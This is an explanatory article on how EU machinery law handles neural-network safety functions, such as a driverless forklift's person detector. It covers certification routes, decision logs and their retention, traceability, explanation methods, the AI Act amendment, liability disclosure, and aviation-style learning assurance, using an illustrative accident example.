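# Decision logs, traceability and explanations for AI in safety-certified machinery

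## How machines are certified, and what changes when the controller is learned

Machinery safety is the field of engineering and law that tries to keep machines from injuring people who work on or near them. In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a machine meets a list of mandatory safety requirements before selling it, and national authorities can review that evidence for years afterwards. The practice developed for guards, switches and software that an engineer can read line by line. Some manufacturers now use neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from example data, for protective jobs such as spotting a person in the path of a vehicle. Typical cases are driverless forklifts and collaborative robots (robot arms that share a workspace with people). An assessor cannot read a network like a circuit diagram, so she depends far more on records of how the developers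 made it, what it did in service and why it produced a given output.

### From hazard to certificate

The governing law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It starts from the hazard, meaning any potential source of injury, such as a loaded forklift rolling down an aisle. Risk combines the likelihood of an injury with its severity, so the same forklift poses little risk in an empty hall at night and much more at shift change.

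The manufacturer is responsible for the risk assessment. It sets the limits of the machine's use (including foreseeable misuse), lists the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides which risks need reducing. It then reduces them in a fixed order, first designing out hazards where possible, then adding protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally telling users about any risk that is still left. A forklift has to move, so protection depends largely on added measures. Many of these are safety functions, which are machine functions whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. One example is stopping when a person is near.

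A safety component is a physical or software part that performs a safety function and whose failure endangers people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation limits the term to parts that a supplier puts on the market independently. A detection network that a forklift maker buys from a vision company can qualify, but one that its own engineers build into the truck counts as an embedded system. The strictest assessment route covers learned systems of both kinds, so the distinction matters less for them.

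Engineers specify how reliable a safety function must be on one of two scales. The performance level, from the standard ISO 13849-1, runs from a to e, and each letter covers a range of probabilities that the function will fail dangerously in an hour of operation. The safety integrity level, from IEC 61508 and its machinery-specific version, IEC 62061, uses numbers for the same purpose. Greater risks require higher levels. Performance level d, which covers the same range as safety integrity level 2, allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. In an illustrative fleet of 100 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, that means one dangerous failure every two to twenty years.

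Engineers devised these bands mainly for parts that break, such as a relay that welds shut or a sensor that stops detecting. For design mistakes, the standards prescribe careful specification, review and testing, because a design mistake has no wear-out rate. A network can overlook a crouching person while the camera, processor and brakes all work, and it would miss the person again if given the same image.

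The manufacturer compiles technical documentation to show that the machine meets the legal requirements. It includes the risk assessment, drawings, test reports and a list of the standards applied. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, the data behind it, and how it was developed and tested. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and fixes the CE marking to the machine.

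### Who does the checking

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, with no outside review before sale. For certain riskier categories, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to assess products. On one common route, EU type-examination, the notified body studies the technical documentation, examines and tests a specimen, and issues a certificate valid for at most five years. If the manufacturer later changes the approved type in a way that may affect conformity, it must report the change and obtain further approval.

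The market surveillance authority is the national authority that checks products already on the market, and it can demand records. When it has reason to suspect a danger, it evaluates the product, and it can require a correction or have the machine withdrawn or recalled. Under the Machinery Regulation, a state must act even against a machine that meets every requirement if its evaluation shows that the machine still presents a risk.

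An accident investigator, who may be a labour inspector, a police officer or an insurer's expert depending on the country, has to find out how a particular person came to be injured. Whether the machine conformed to the law is only part of that. The findings can also influence the rules, because the European Commission has to consider known accidents and serious near misses when it reviews which machines need an outside assessment.

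### What a neural network is

The example is a driverless forklift in a distribution warehouse, and its figures are invented. It shares the aisles with people who pick goods from the shelves. Under the Machinery Regulation, an autonomous vehicle must operate inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. This forklift has a forward camera and a neural network that detects people in the images and triggers braking. It has no separate safety monitor (a simpler, separately verified component that can override the network).

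The camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each colour at each point. The network consists of many small units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by numbers of its own, called weights, adds up the products and a constant b, and in a common design replaces any negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The last layer converts its result to a score between 0 and 1, and the forklift brakes when the score reaches 0.5.

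Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. They start with random values and feed in images that people have labelled "person" or "no person". After each batch, an algorithm works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and shifts the weight slightly that way. After many rounds, the developers have a file of, say, ten million numbers that detects people fairly well.

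A conventional forklift may use a laser scanner to measure the distance to whatever is in front of it. Its rule might be to cut the drive and brake if anything in its path is closer than 2.5 metres. A reviewer can trace the 2.5 to a stopping-distance calculation. The network in a learned controller has no line about crouching people or people carrying boxes. A single weight may be 0.0173, which means nothing by itself because any behaviour comes from huge numbers of weights acting together. Researchers can sometimes work out what a group of weights does, but they cannot yet review a whole network the way they review code.

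Under the Machinery Regulation, authorities may ask for the source code or programming logic of safety software when they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", a definition that suits a learned controller poorly. The forklift's readable code may be a few hundred lines that multiply and add, and those lines would be much the same if the network had learned a different task.

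### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

Most developers stop training the network before the truck is sold. The weights in the truck are then a fixed file, and the network is called frozen. If it fails to detect someone in March, it is the same network that the assessor examined in October, unless somebody has installed an update. The warehouse can still change, and new lighting or winter coats can produce images unlike anything in the training data. A manufacturer may also collect images from its trucks, retrain the network in-house and send out a new version. The result is a series of frozen networks, each with its own file to compare against the approved one.

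A network that keeps learning in use changes its own weights. Within weeks, two trucks from the same production line can have different weights, and both may differ from the specimen that the notified body tested. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need the weights from that moment. The European Union does not forbid such machines, but it requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from any foreseeable, intended evolution of their behaviour. It also bars changes to settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Intertek (2025), a testing company, says the vast majority of deployed AI systems are frozen, meaning that they do not keep learning in use.

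The difference may decide who has to approve the forklift. A manufacturer of conventional devices for detecting people can assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of compliance) covering all the relevant requirements. For learned safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", it must use a notified body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists these among six categories that require outside assessment. Whether this rule covers a frozen network depends on whether the network's behaviour counts as self-evolving.

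On the plain meaning of the words, a frozen network does not count. The lawmakers also seem to have had in mind machines that go on learning. The preamble that Parliament adopted in April 2023, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), describes machinery that "can learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. Intertek looks instead at what a system can do, regardless of when it learned, and on that reading frozen networks count. This reading has some merit. If nearly every network on the market is frozen, the narrow reading leaves the category almost empty. Also, one of the grounds for putting a technology in the strictest group is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and freezing the weights does little to remove that uncertainty.

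Official guidance has not yet settled whether frozen networks are covered. The European Commission released four chapters of its guide to the Machinery Regulation in November 2026, none of them on learned safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software vendor's ongoing account of the drafting, the editorial group had not fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions as of October. A cautious manufacturer will assume that its frozen network is covered.

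More detailed requirements are also coming. In July 2026 the European Union took machinery out of most of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and instructed the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The forklift is the kind of machine these requirements concern, because *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (EUROGIP, 2026) gives vision systems that detect humans as an example of AI that affects safety.

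### Three audit questions

Whatever the final wording of the law, an assessor or investigator facing a learned controller wants to know three things.

1. Was the machine built and updated as approved? Traceability answers this. It is the ability to follow a documented link from a safety requirement to the data, model, tests and software version that meet it, and back.
2. What did it do? The decision log answers this. It is the time-stamped record of the controller's inputs, outputs, internal states and actions in operation.
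3. Why did it do it? An explanation answers this. It is a statement, in a form a person can use, of why the controller produced a given output.

With the laser scanner, a single document largely answers all of these questions. The rule is in the approved software, so anyone who knows the measured distance can work out what the truck should have done and why. With a neural network, the questions have to be answered separately.

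Suppose the forklift is travelling at 2 metres per second. It needs about 1.7 metres to stop, counting a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared. A worker is crouching at a bottom shelf six metres ahead, and for the next 2.4 seconds the score stays near 0.3. She stands up when the truck is 1.2 metres away. The score jumps to 0.8, the brakes come on, and the truck hits her at roughly 1.3 metres per second and breaks her ankle. (All these figures are illustrative.)

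If the manufacturer's traceability is flawless, the investigator can confirm that the truck was running version 4.2 of the network, that the notified body had certified that version, and that the network had passed a test for every safety requirement. These records rule out the installation of the wrong software, but she still can't tell from them whether the camera detected the worker.

The log shows that the images were sharp, the scores were low, and the controller sent no brake command until the last moment. If it had shown a score of 0.8 from six metres away and an immediate brake command, but the truck had rolled on because a valve had stuck, the same broken ankle would have been a case for the brake supplier. But the log records the score of 0.3 without the reason for it. The network may rely on heads and shoulders at standing height, or the worker's vest may have been the colour of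 the shelving. Each possibility calls for a different repair, and to check either she has to go back to the training images, which she can find only if the traceability is good.

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a similar event from the trade union side. A forklift has a driver and an AI system that is supposed to brake before a collision. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. No record exists from which anyone could tell whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. The example is part of an argument for stricter law and is little evidence of how often such things happen, but it describes the investigator's position exactly. The driverless truck also has no driver to brake in time. A remote supervisor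 may stop it, but its control system has to perform the safety functions by itself.

A breach of the certification rules can be mistaken for the cause of an accident. Suppose the truck had been running version 4.3, which the manufacturer installed without telling the notified body. If the change could affect safety, that is a breach, and it looks like the cause. The investigator can test this by running the recorded images through version 4.2, the approved network. If it also scores the crouching worker at 0.3, the update was still a breach but did not cause the ankle injury.

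### Explanation, justification and interpretability

Manufacturers and authorities often use "explain" for both explanation and justification. An explanation of the miss describes what produced the score of 0.3. A justification gives reasons to accept a decision or to trust the system that makes it. If the network found 99.9 per cent of the people in 50,000 test images (again an invented figure), that is a reason to let the truck into the warehouse, but it doesn't explain this miss. A decision can also be right even when its explanation is a reason to distrust the system. Suppose the truck correctly stops for a man at a crossing, but the network was responding to the yellow floor marking on which people usually stand. That is worrying because the network may miss a person standing somewhere else.

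A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to read. The laser scanner's rule is interpretable, so reading it is enough to explain its output. A network with ten million weights is not, so the explanation has to come from an additional method, such as one that marks the parts of the image that most influenced the score. That method can be wrong about the network. The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it describes what actually determined the output. If the method points to a person's crouching posture when the problem was the colour of their vest, the manufacturer will add a thousand images of crouching people in other vests, retrain the network and return the truck to the same aisle without having addressed the vest colour.

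## Finding out which records the law requires and who may see them

An investigator who suspects that the colour of the worker's vest played a part needs the images from the aisle, the version of the network that processed them and an account of the training data. She can get these only if somebody kept them and the law allows her to request them. Most of the duties to keep and disclose records come from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), especially Annex III, which lists the safety requirements for machines. The 2006 directive that it replaces on 20 January 2027 did not require a log of software versions or decisions.

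### Changes to the software

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III deals with corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate interference with a machine's software, data or connections. The manufacturer has to identify and protect the software and data that compliance depends on. The truck must be able to show, "at all times in an easily accessible form", which software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

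Section 1.2.1, on control systems, adds a tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine has gone on the market or into service. The log must remain available for five years after the upload. The duty also applies to conventional machines, so a truck with a laser scanner needs a tracing log as much as one with a camera and a network.

The regulation's wording suits ordinary software better than learned software. An update to a network may change only its weights. The regulation does not define "safety software", so a manufacturer could argue that weights are data and need no log entry. A truck could then receive an entirely different detector without the change being logged. Treating every new weights file as a new version avoids this problem and takes almost no effort.

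The rules are harder to apply to a network that keeps learning in use, because its weights change on the truck without an upload. Section 1.1.9 probably covers those changes as modifications of the installed software, but it sets no period for keeping the evidence. The five-year period runs from the upload, so it has no obvious starting date when a technician only raises the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The tracing log does not include the version that left the factory, so an investigator has to find it in the technical documentation.

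One of the four guide chapters that the European Commission released in November 2026 covers section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, according to IBF Solutions. Point (f) covers the tracing log. The Commission confirmed at its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, that the guide is not binding. Member states also warned there, in a discussion of seat belts, that courts would follow the legal text. Many of the position papers before that meeting asked for a delay to both sections, to align them with the EU's separate law on the security of digital products, but the Commission did not foresee one. A European standard, EN 50742, is meant to supply the technical detail, and its draft covers the design of logging and evidence collection, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

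### Decisions

Section 1.2.1 adds a duty for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must record "data on the safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year after collection. The year runs separately for each piece of data, so the oldest entries in the log expire day by day.

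The regulation does not define "decision-making process". On the narrowest reading, the manufacturer could log only the commands. For the crouching worker, the log would then show 2.4 seconds without a brake command, followed by a brake command. A frozen camera or hung software would produce the same record, so an investigator could not tell whether the network was at fault. On the widest reading, the log would include every intermediate value in the network for every image, and nobody could interpret most of those values.

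The stated purpose of the data helps to choose between these. An authority uses the data to check conformity with Annex III, which requires, among other things, that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. For a camera-based detector, the authority needs at least the time, the image or some way to recover it, the score, the threshold, the software version and the command. This is an inference from the purpose, and a court or a future guide chapter might require less. The chapter on the tracing log does not cover this duty.

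The duty also has to cover decisions to do nothing. A manufacturer could save storage by recording data only when the truck brakes, but the log would then leave out every case where the system missed a person and the truck drove on towards them, which is what an investigator most needs to see.

The regulation also does not specify where the data should be stored. The manufacturer must build the recording function, but the truck is in a customer's warehouse, and the data may be in the truck's memory, on the customer's server or in the manufacturer's cloud storage. If the customer scraps the truck after four months, the data in its memory may be lost. The manufacturer therefore needs a contract that sets out who stores the data and who hands it over.

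### Whether the duties cover a frozen network

Whether the law requires a decision log and assessment by a notified body depends on what "self-evolving" means. The plain meaning excludes a network whose weights are fixed after training, but Intertek applies the term to nearly every trained system, including pre-trained classifiers and reinforcement learning systems with fixed weights.

The preamble to the European Union's regulation, which explains the law's purpose but is not binding, supports both sides. It exempts software from the rules on outside assessment if the software is "incapable of learning or evolving" and its developers programmed it only for particular automatic tasks. A frozen network in a truck meets the first condition because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second badly because it learned to pick out people from examples rather than being programmed to do so. The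 preamble also lists the characteristics that make self-evolving systems risky: data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network has the first two from the day of sale.

The operative text suggests the opposite, because its provisions on an "intended evolution" of behaviour and on a "learning phase" both rest on the assumption that something changes after the sale. The drafting history also suggests a narrower scope. An early draft of the list covered all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, and the lawmakers replaced that with the present wording. They clearly meant to leave something out, though it may have been only conventional code.

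The narrow reading fits the law's wording better, but the broad one fits the lawmakers' reasons, so a manufacturer cannot be confident of either. Keeping a decision log that isn't required only adds some storage costs, which is a much smaller mistake than leaving out a required one. In that case the manufacturer has sold trucks that do not comply, and it cannot recreate the lost data.

The notified body costs more, but the dispute may not decide whether a company needs one. Even on the narrow reading, a vision company that sells a people-detecting camera as a separate protective device can avoid using one only if harmonised standards fully cover the camera. Participants at the April meeting raised concerns that existing standards only partly cover the new AI requirements. If no standard covers learned detection, the company needs a notified body.

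The two provisions are also worded differently. The categories for outside assessment refer to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". The logging duty leaves out machine learning and adds the condition about autonomy. A learned detector on a fixed press might therefore need assessment by a notified body but not a decision log. The driverless forklift is autonomous, so the two questions largely have the same answer for it.

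A type-examination certificate under the 2006 directive stays valid until it expires, but the European Commission expects the product to meet the new AI requirements as well, where they apply. A notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only the AI requirements. A forklift maker that buys an already certified detector does not need a second outside assessment merely because it builds the detector into a truck. The maker may then hold a certificate while the supplier holds the training records, so the purchase contract has to give the maker access to those records.

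### Who may ask, and for what

Both logs exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine, on a reasoned request from a competent national authority. The injured worker, her employer and the employer's insurer have no right to the data under this clause. An accident investigator has that right only if she works for a competent authority, as she may in countries where the labour inspectorate also monitors the machinery market. Elsewhere she may have to persuade the market surveillance authority to request the data for a reason that concerns conformity. A suspicion that the detector misses crouching people, contrary to section 1.2.1, should be enough, but wanting to know why a woman broke her ankle may not be.

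Police and prosecutors have their own powers to obtain evidence. A product safety rule is unlikely to remove those powers, though the clause does not address whether it does.

Read strictly, the clause would also stop the manufacturer's engineers from opening the log to find out why a truck failed to detect someone, or from using the images to retrain the network. That is hard to reconcile with other duties in the same regulation. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its machines do not conform must correct them immediately. Where the risks justify it, the manufacturer must also test samples of machines already on the market and investigate the results. A more workable reading is that the clause restricts only the log the law requires, so the manufacturer may keep other records for other purposes. Those records need their own legal basis, because recognisable pictures of people at work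 are personal data. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, it would be prudent to store the required log and the other records separately.

The technical documentation starts earlier than the logs, and the manufacturer must keep it longer, for at least ten years after the machine goes on the market. The notified body sees it during the assessment, and authorities can demand it afterwards. It includes the "source code or programming logic" of safety software, but the regulation does not define programming logic. For a neural network, the term could mean a diagram of the layers or the file of weights, and only the weights would let an authority run the network.

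The documentation only has to describe the training data, and only "where appropriate". A hypothetical manufacturer with 200,000 labelled images might meet this requirement with a two-page description, without handing over any of the images. An authority that wants the images would do better to rely on the manufacturer's general duty to provide all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. According to the preamble, confidentiality rules should protect manufacturers when authorities trace machinery data, so a manufacturer can ask for confidential treatment but cannot refuse access on grounds of confidentiality.

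Access to a log is useful only if someone can read the file. The regulation requires documentation in a language that the authority can easily understand, but this presumably means a human language such as Dutch or Polish, not a documented file format. DGUV's *GS-IFA-M25* (2026), a test protocol from the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, is more practical because it requires manufacturers to submit instructions for reading out and interpreting the log data.

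Section 1.1.6(g), part of the rules on ergonomics, requires self-evolving autonomous machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, "such as what it is going to do and why". A display reading "Stopping: person ahead" would probably satisfy this requirement. The duty covers only planned actions, so it gives nobody a right to an explanation after an accident, and a truck that has failed to detect a person has no planned stop to communicate. It also covers only operators, whom the regulation defines as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The woman crouching at the shelf is doing none of these things. The regulation calls her an exposed person, and section 1.1.6(g) does not require the truck to communicate anything to her.

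### A worked timeline

Suppose the manufacturer sells the forklift on 1 March 2027 and uploads version 4.2 of the network on 1 June 2028. The accident happens that same afternoon. (The dates are illustrative, and the example assumes that the decision log is compulsory for this truck.)

| Record | Available until at least | Who can obtain it under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 1 March 2037 | Notified body during assessment; authorities on request |
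| Identity of the installed software | As long as the truck is in use | No restriction stated |
| Tracing log entry for version 4.2 | 1 June 2033 | Competent authority, on a reasoned request |
| Decision data from 1 June 2028 | 1 June 2029 | Competent authority, on a reasoned request |

An authority that sends its request in September 2029 can establish that the truck was running version 4.2 and read how the developers tested it. It may also obtain the weights and test the detector on new pictures of crouching people. If the detector misses most of them, that is strong evidence of a general defect. But the images and scores from the afternoon of the accident may no longer exist, and without them the authority cannot prove that the defect caused the injury.

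A fifteen-month delay is not unusual, because an authority may see a pattern only after similar accidents in several warehouses, when the data from the earliest ones have expired. Even a request in May 2029 could fail, because the regulation has no rule that pauses the retention period once a request arrives or an accident happens. In the first days after an accident, an investigator should ask for a copy of the data and written confirmation that nobody will overwrite the original.

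### The move out of the AI Act

The AI Act would have added a second set of record duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 11 requires much more technical documentation about the network than the Machinery Regulation does, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and labelling of the training data, and dated and signed test reports. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it performs in service. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months.

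Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use the system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for them to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its accuracy and limits, how to collect and read the logs, and any features that help to explain an output. Human supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, override it and stop it. Neither article requires an explanation of each decision.

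The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how such duties apply to machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Products covered by Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles, such as the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, apply to products covered by Section B laws, which include those on aviation and motor vehicles. For these products, the requirements themselves have to come through each sector's own law.

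For machinery, the Commission must write the requirements into Annex III by delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 11 to 14, and its provisions on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend that by two more, so the Commission needs to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting that date. It normally publishes drafts for four weeks of comment on its "Have your say" website, so a manufacturer designing a log now can look for drafts there.

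In the interim, the Machinery Regulation's duties apply from January 2027, and the AI Act's logging and documentation duties do not apply to machinery. Manufacturers may still use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, a high-risk system that complies with the AI Act standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.

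The uncertainty about frozen networks remains under the new regime. A safety component counts as high-risk only if the product requires an outside conformity assessment. If a frozen network does not trigger one, the delegated acts may not apply to it either. The amending regulation's preamble slightly weakens this conclusion, because it allows for a high-risk system to be part of a product whose maker uses harmonised standards instead of a notified body.

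The official reason for the move, given in the preamble of the amending regulation, is that applying both laws to the same machine "might lead to overlaps" and that the specific nature of machinery justifies a sectoral approach. For example, the forklift maker would have had to design one log under the Machinery Regulation, with a one-year period and a narrow purpose, and another under the AI Act, with a six-month minimum and a broad purpose. It would also have had to describe the same training data twice and might have faced two sets of questions from assessors.

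Other parts of the same preamble weaken this argument. In them, the lawmakers describe the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and they point to existing provisions that let a manufacturer combine its paperwork under the two regimes. Those provisions might have dealt with much of the burden without any need to move machinery.

Critics worry about delay and weaker protection. Ståhl and Romani argued, from a trade union perspective, that simpler rules must not mean less safety for workers. The high-risk requirements for products such as machinery were due to apply in August 2027, but workers must now wait a year longer for them. Lawmakers postponed the requirements for other products as well, so the move to Section B did not cause the delay. But the move made the content of the machinery requirements depend on acts that the Commission has to adopt. If the Commission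 adopts them late, machinery will have no equivalent of Articles 11 to 14 until then.

The Commission's acts could also require less than the AI Act does. They must ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act, which leaves the Commission some discretion. They amend a list of requirements for the design and construction of machines, where a duty to report serious incidents would fit awkwardly. The AI Act also obliges companies that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but that article is not among those the Commission must reflect. The warehouse operator, who may have the only copy of the data, could therefore have no duty of its own to keep it.

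Changing the purpose of the log would help the investigator most. Article 12 envisages logs for monitoring and spotting risks, whereas the Machinery Regulation reserves its decision data for demonstrating conformity to an authority. The Commission has the power to add requirements to Annex III, but if it leaves the word "exclusively" in place, manufacturers will have to work out how the same data can serve both rules. The delegated acts may not close the gap in September 2029 either, because the period they must reflect is a minimum of six months.

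### Disclosure to an injured person

The worker with the broken ankle can get the records through a court. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under Article 9, a person who claims compensation and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer then has to hand over the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way, which could help the worker more than a raw file of scores and weights.

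A manufacturer that fails to disclose such evidence must rebut a presumption that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm in question. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. A forklift maker that leaves out the decision log because it considers its network frozen therefore risks a dispute with an authority, and a court that reads "self-evolving" broadly could also count the missing log against it.

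The directive does not oblige anyone to keep evidence for a future claim. A claimant normally has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. If the worker knew all this on the day of the accident, she could sue until June 2031, two years after the decision data may lawfully be deleted. The manufacturer could then say that the data are no longer at its disposal. A court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, but she would be much better off with the images. Her lawyer should write to the manufacturer and the warehouse within the first year and ask both to preserve the data. The manufacturer could cite the "exclusively" clause to avoid handing over the compulsory log, but this argument is doubtful because Article 9 covers relevant evidence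 in general and makes no exception for records that the manufacturer created for an authority.

### The United States and Great Britain

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation and no general duty to log a machine's decisions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, mainly regulates employers. A covered employer must record a broken ankle in its injury records and keep those records for five years after the end of the calendar year they cover. The entry describes the injury but need not include data from the machine's controller.

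American courts fill part of the gap. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, each side in a lawsuit can demand any relevant, non-privileged material that is proportionate to the case. A party must preserve electronic data once it can reasonably anticipate litigation. If data are lost because it failed to take reasonable steps, and they cannot be replaced, the court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the court may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. This duty begins with the accident and has no fixed end, whereas European law requires data to be kept for only a year after they are recorded, even if there has been an accident. However, the American rules do not require a manufacturer to record the scores in the first place, as European law does for self-evolving controllers.

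Great Britain kept the substance of the EU's 2006 directive when it left the EU. Its Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 require the manufacturer to keep a technical file for at least ten years, but they don't require a decision log. In England and Wales, a likely claimant can ask a court to order disclosure before proceedings start. This helps with data that are kept only briefly, provided the truck recorded them.

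## Tracing a trained model back to its requirements and data

Suppose an authority has obtained the technical documentation for the truck that hit the crouching worker. The authority's engineers want to know whether the developers intended the truck to detect crouching people, and how they gave it that ability. Makers of conventional safety software have had an established way to show this for decades. That method doesn't work for a trained network, and the methods that replace it trace the data instead of the code.

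### How engineers trace conventional software

Aviation has the strictest traceability rules. Under DO-178C, the 2011 standard that American and European authorities accept for aircraft software, developers break each system requirement into high-level software requirements and then into low-level ones. A low-level requirement must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The developers record which higher requirement each one comes from, which code implements it and which tests check it.

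The laser scanner is an easy example. The truck must stop before it reaches a person in its path. The high-level software requirement is to brake if anything in the path is closer than 2.5 metres. The low-level requirement is to compare the shortest measured distance with 2.5 metres every 20 milliseconds and switch on the brake output if the distance is smaller. One line of code implements this. A tester puts a box at 2.4 metres and then at 2.6 metres, and files the results under the requirement's number.

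An assessor can follow these links down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and up from the code to find any that no requirement calls for. Such code is dangerous because nobody has thought about what it might do. For all but the lowest safety-related level, DO-178C adds a check called structural coverage, in which the developers run the tests they derived from the requirements and measure which parts of the code ran. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

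IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard that defines the safety integrity levels, has a similar traceability chain. Its software part recommends tracing in both directions at levels 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at levels 3 and 4. It also advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" from level 2 upwards. That entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while a system is running, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on neural networks. The entry gives no method for tracing a trained detector.

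### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the manufacturer decides that the camera network must also detect kneeling people. The developers leave the code unchanged, add images of kneeling people and retrain the network, which slightly changes nearly all of its ten million weights. No single weight represents kneeling people, so an assessor cannot trace an individual weight back to a particular requirement.

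The trace from a trained model back to its requirements lacks low-level requirements. Developers use a network because nobody can write down, for example, which patterns of brightness make up a kneeling person. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". In effect, the labelled images replace the low-level requirements, but each image gives the right answer for only one case. With 200,000 images, the developers have specified 200,000 cases, and training determines the model's answers in all others in a way that nobody wrote down or reviewed.

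Structural coverage also stops being useful. A single picture of an empty aisle runs practically every line of the network's code, so developers can reach full coverage with one test that doesn't show how the network handles kneeling people.

The aviation industry looked into this early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written jointly with the European standards body EUROCAE, compared existing aviation standards with how developers build learned systems. It concluded that those standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems (Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*).

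### Learning assurance, step by step

The most detailed public replacement is learning assurance, a method from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. It consists of planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the model meets its requirements, including on inputs it has not seen before. EASA (2026) explained in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the method covers data because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". EASA's first concept paper on machine learning sets out the steps, which a forklift maker can also follow, from planning through data management and training to checks on the version that runs in the aircraft.

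The trace begins with the operating conditions, which EASA calls the operational design domain. For the forklift, these might be indoor aisles, light between 50 and 500 lux, speeds up to 2 metres per second, and people who stand, walk, kneel or crouch, some half hidden by pallets. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls this domain crucial to the developer's argument because it guides the selection, collection and preparation of the data. A mistake here is also the hardest to notice later. If nobody lists vests that match the colour of the shelving, no data requirement covers them, and every later record can be complete and correct without mentioning them.

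The developers then turn the conditions into data requirements. Four light levels, five postures, four distances, three degrees of concealment and ten clothing colours already make 2,400 combinations, and 50 images of each would come to 120,000. (These figures, like all those for the forklift, are illustrative.) No manufacturer covers every combination equally, so each has to decide which ones matter most for safety and write down why. An assessor can learn a lot from those reasons.

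The manufacturer needs to record where and when each image was taken, which camera was used, who labelled it, which version of the labelling instructions they followed and who checked the label. The instructions have to define how to label ambiguous cases, such as whether a pair of legs behind a pallet counts as a person. Labelling errors are common even in widely used datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. A manufacturer with that error rate in its test labels could not tell whether its network misses 1 per cent of people or 3 per cent.

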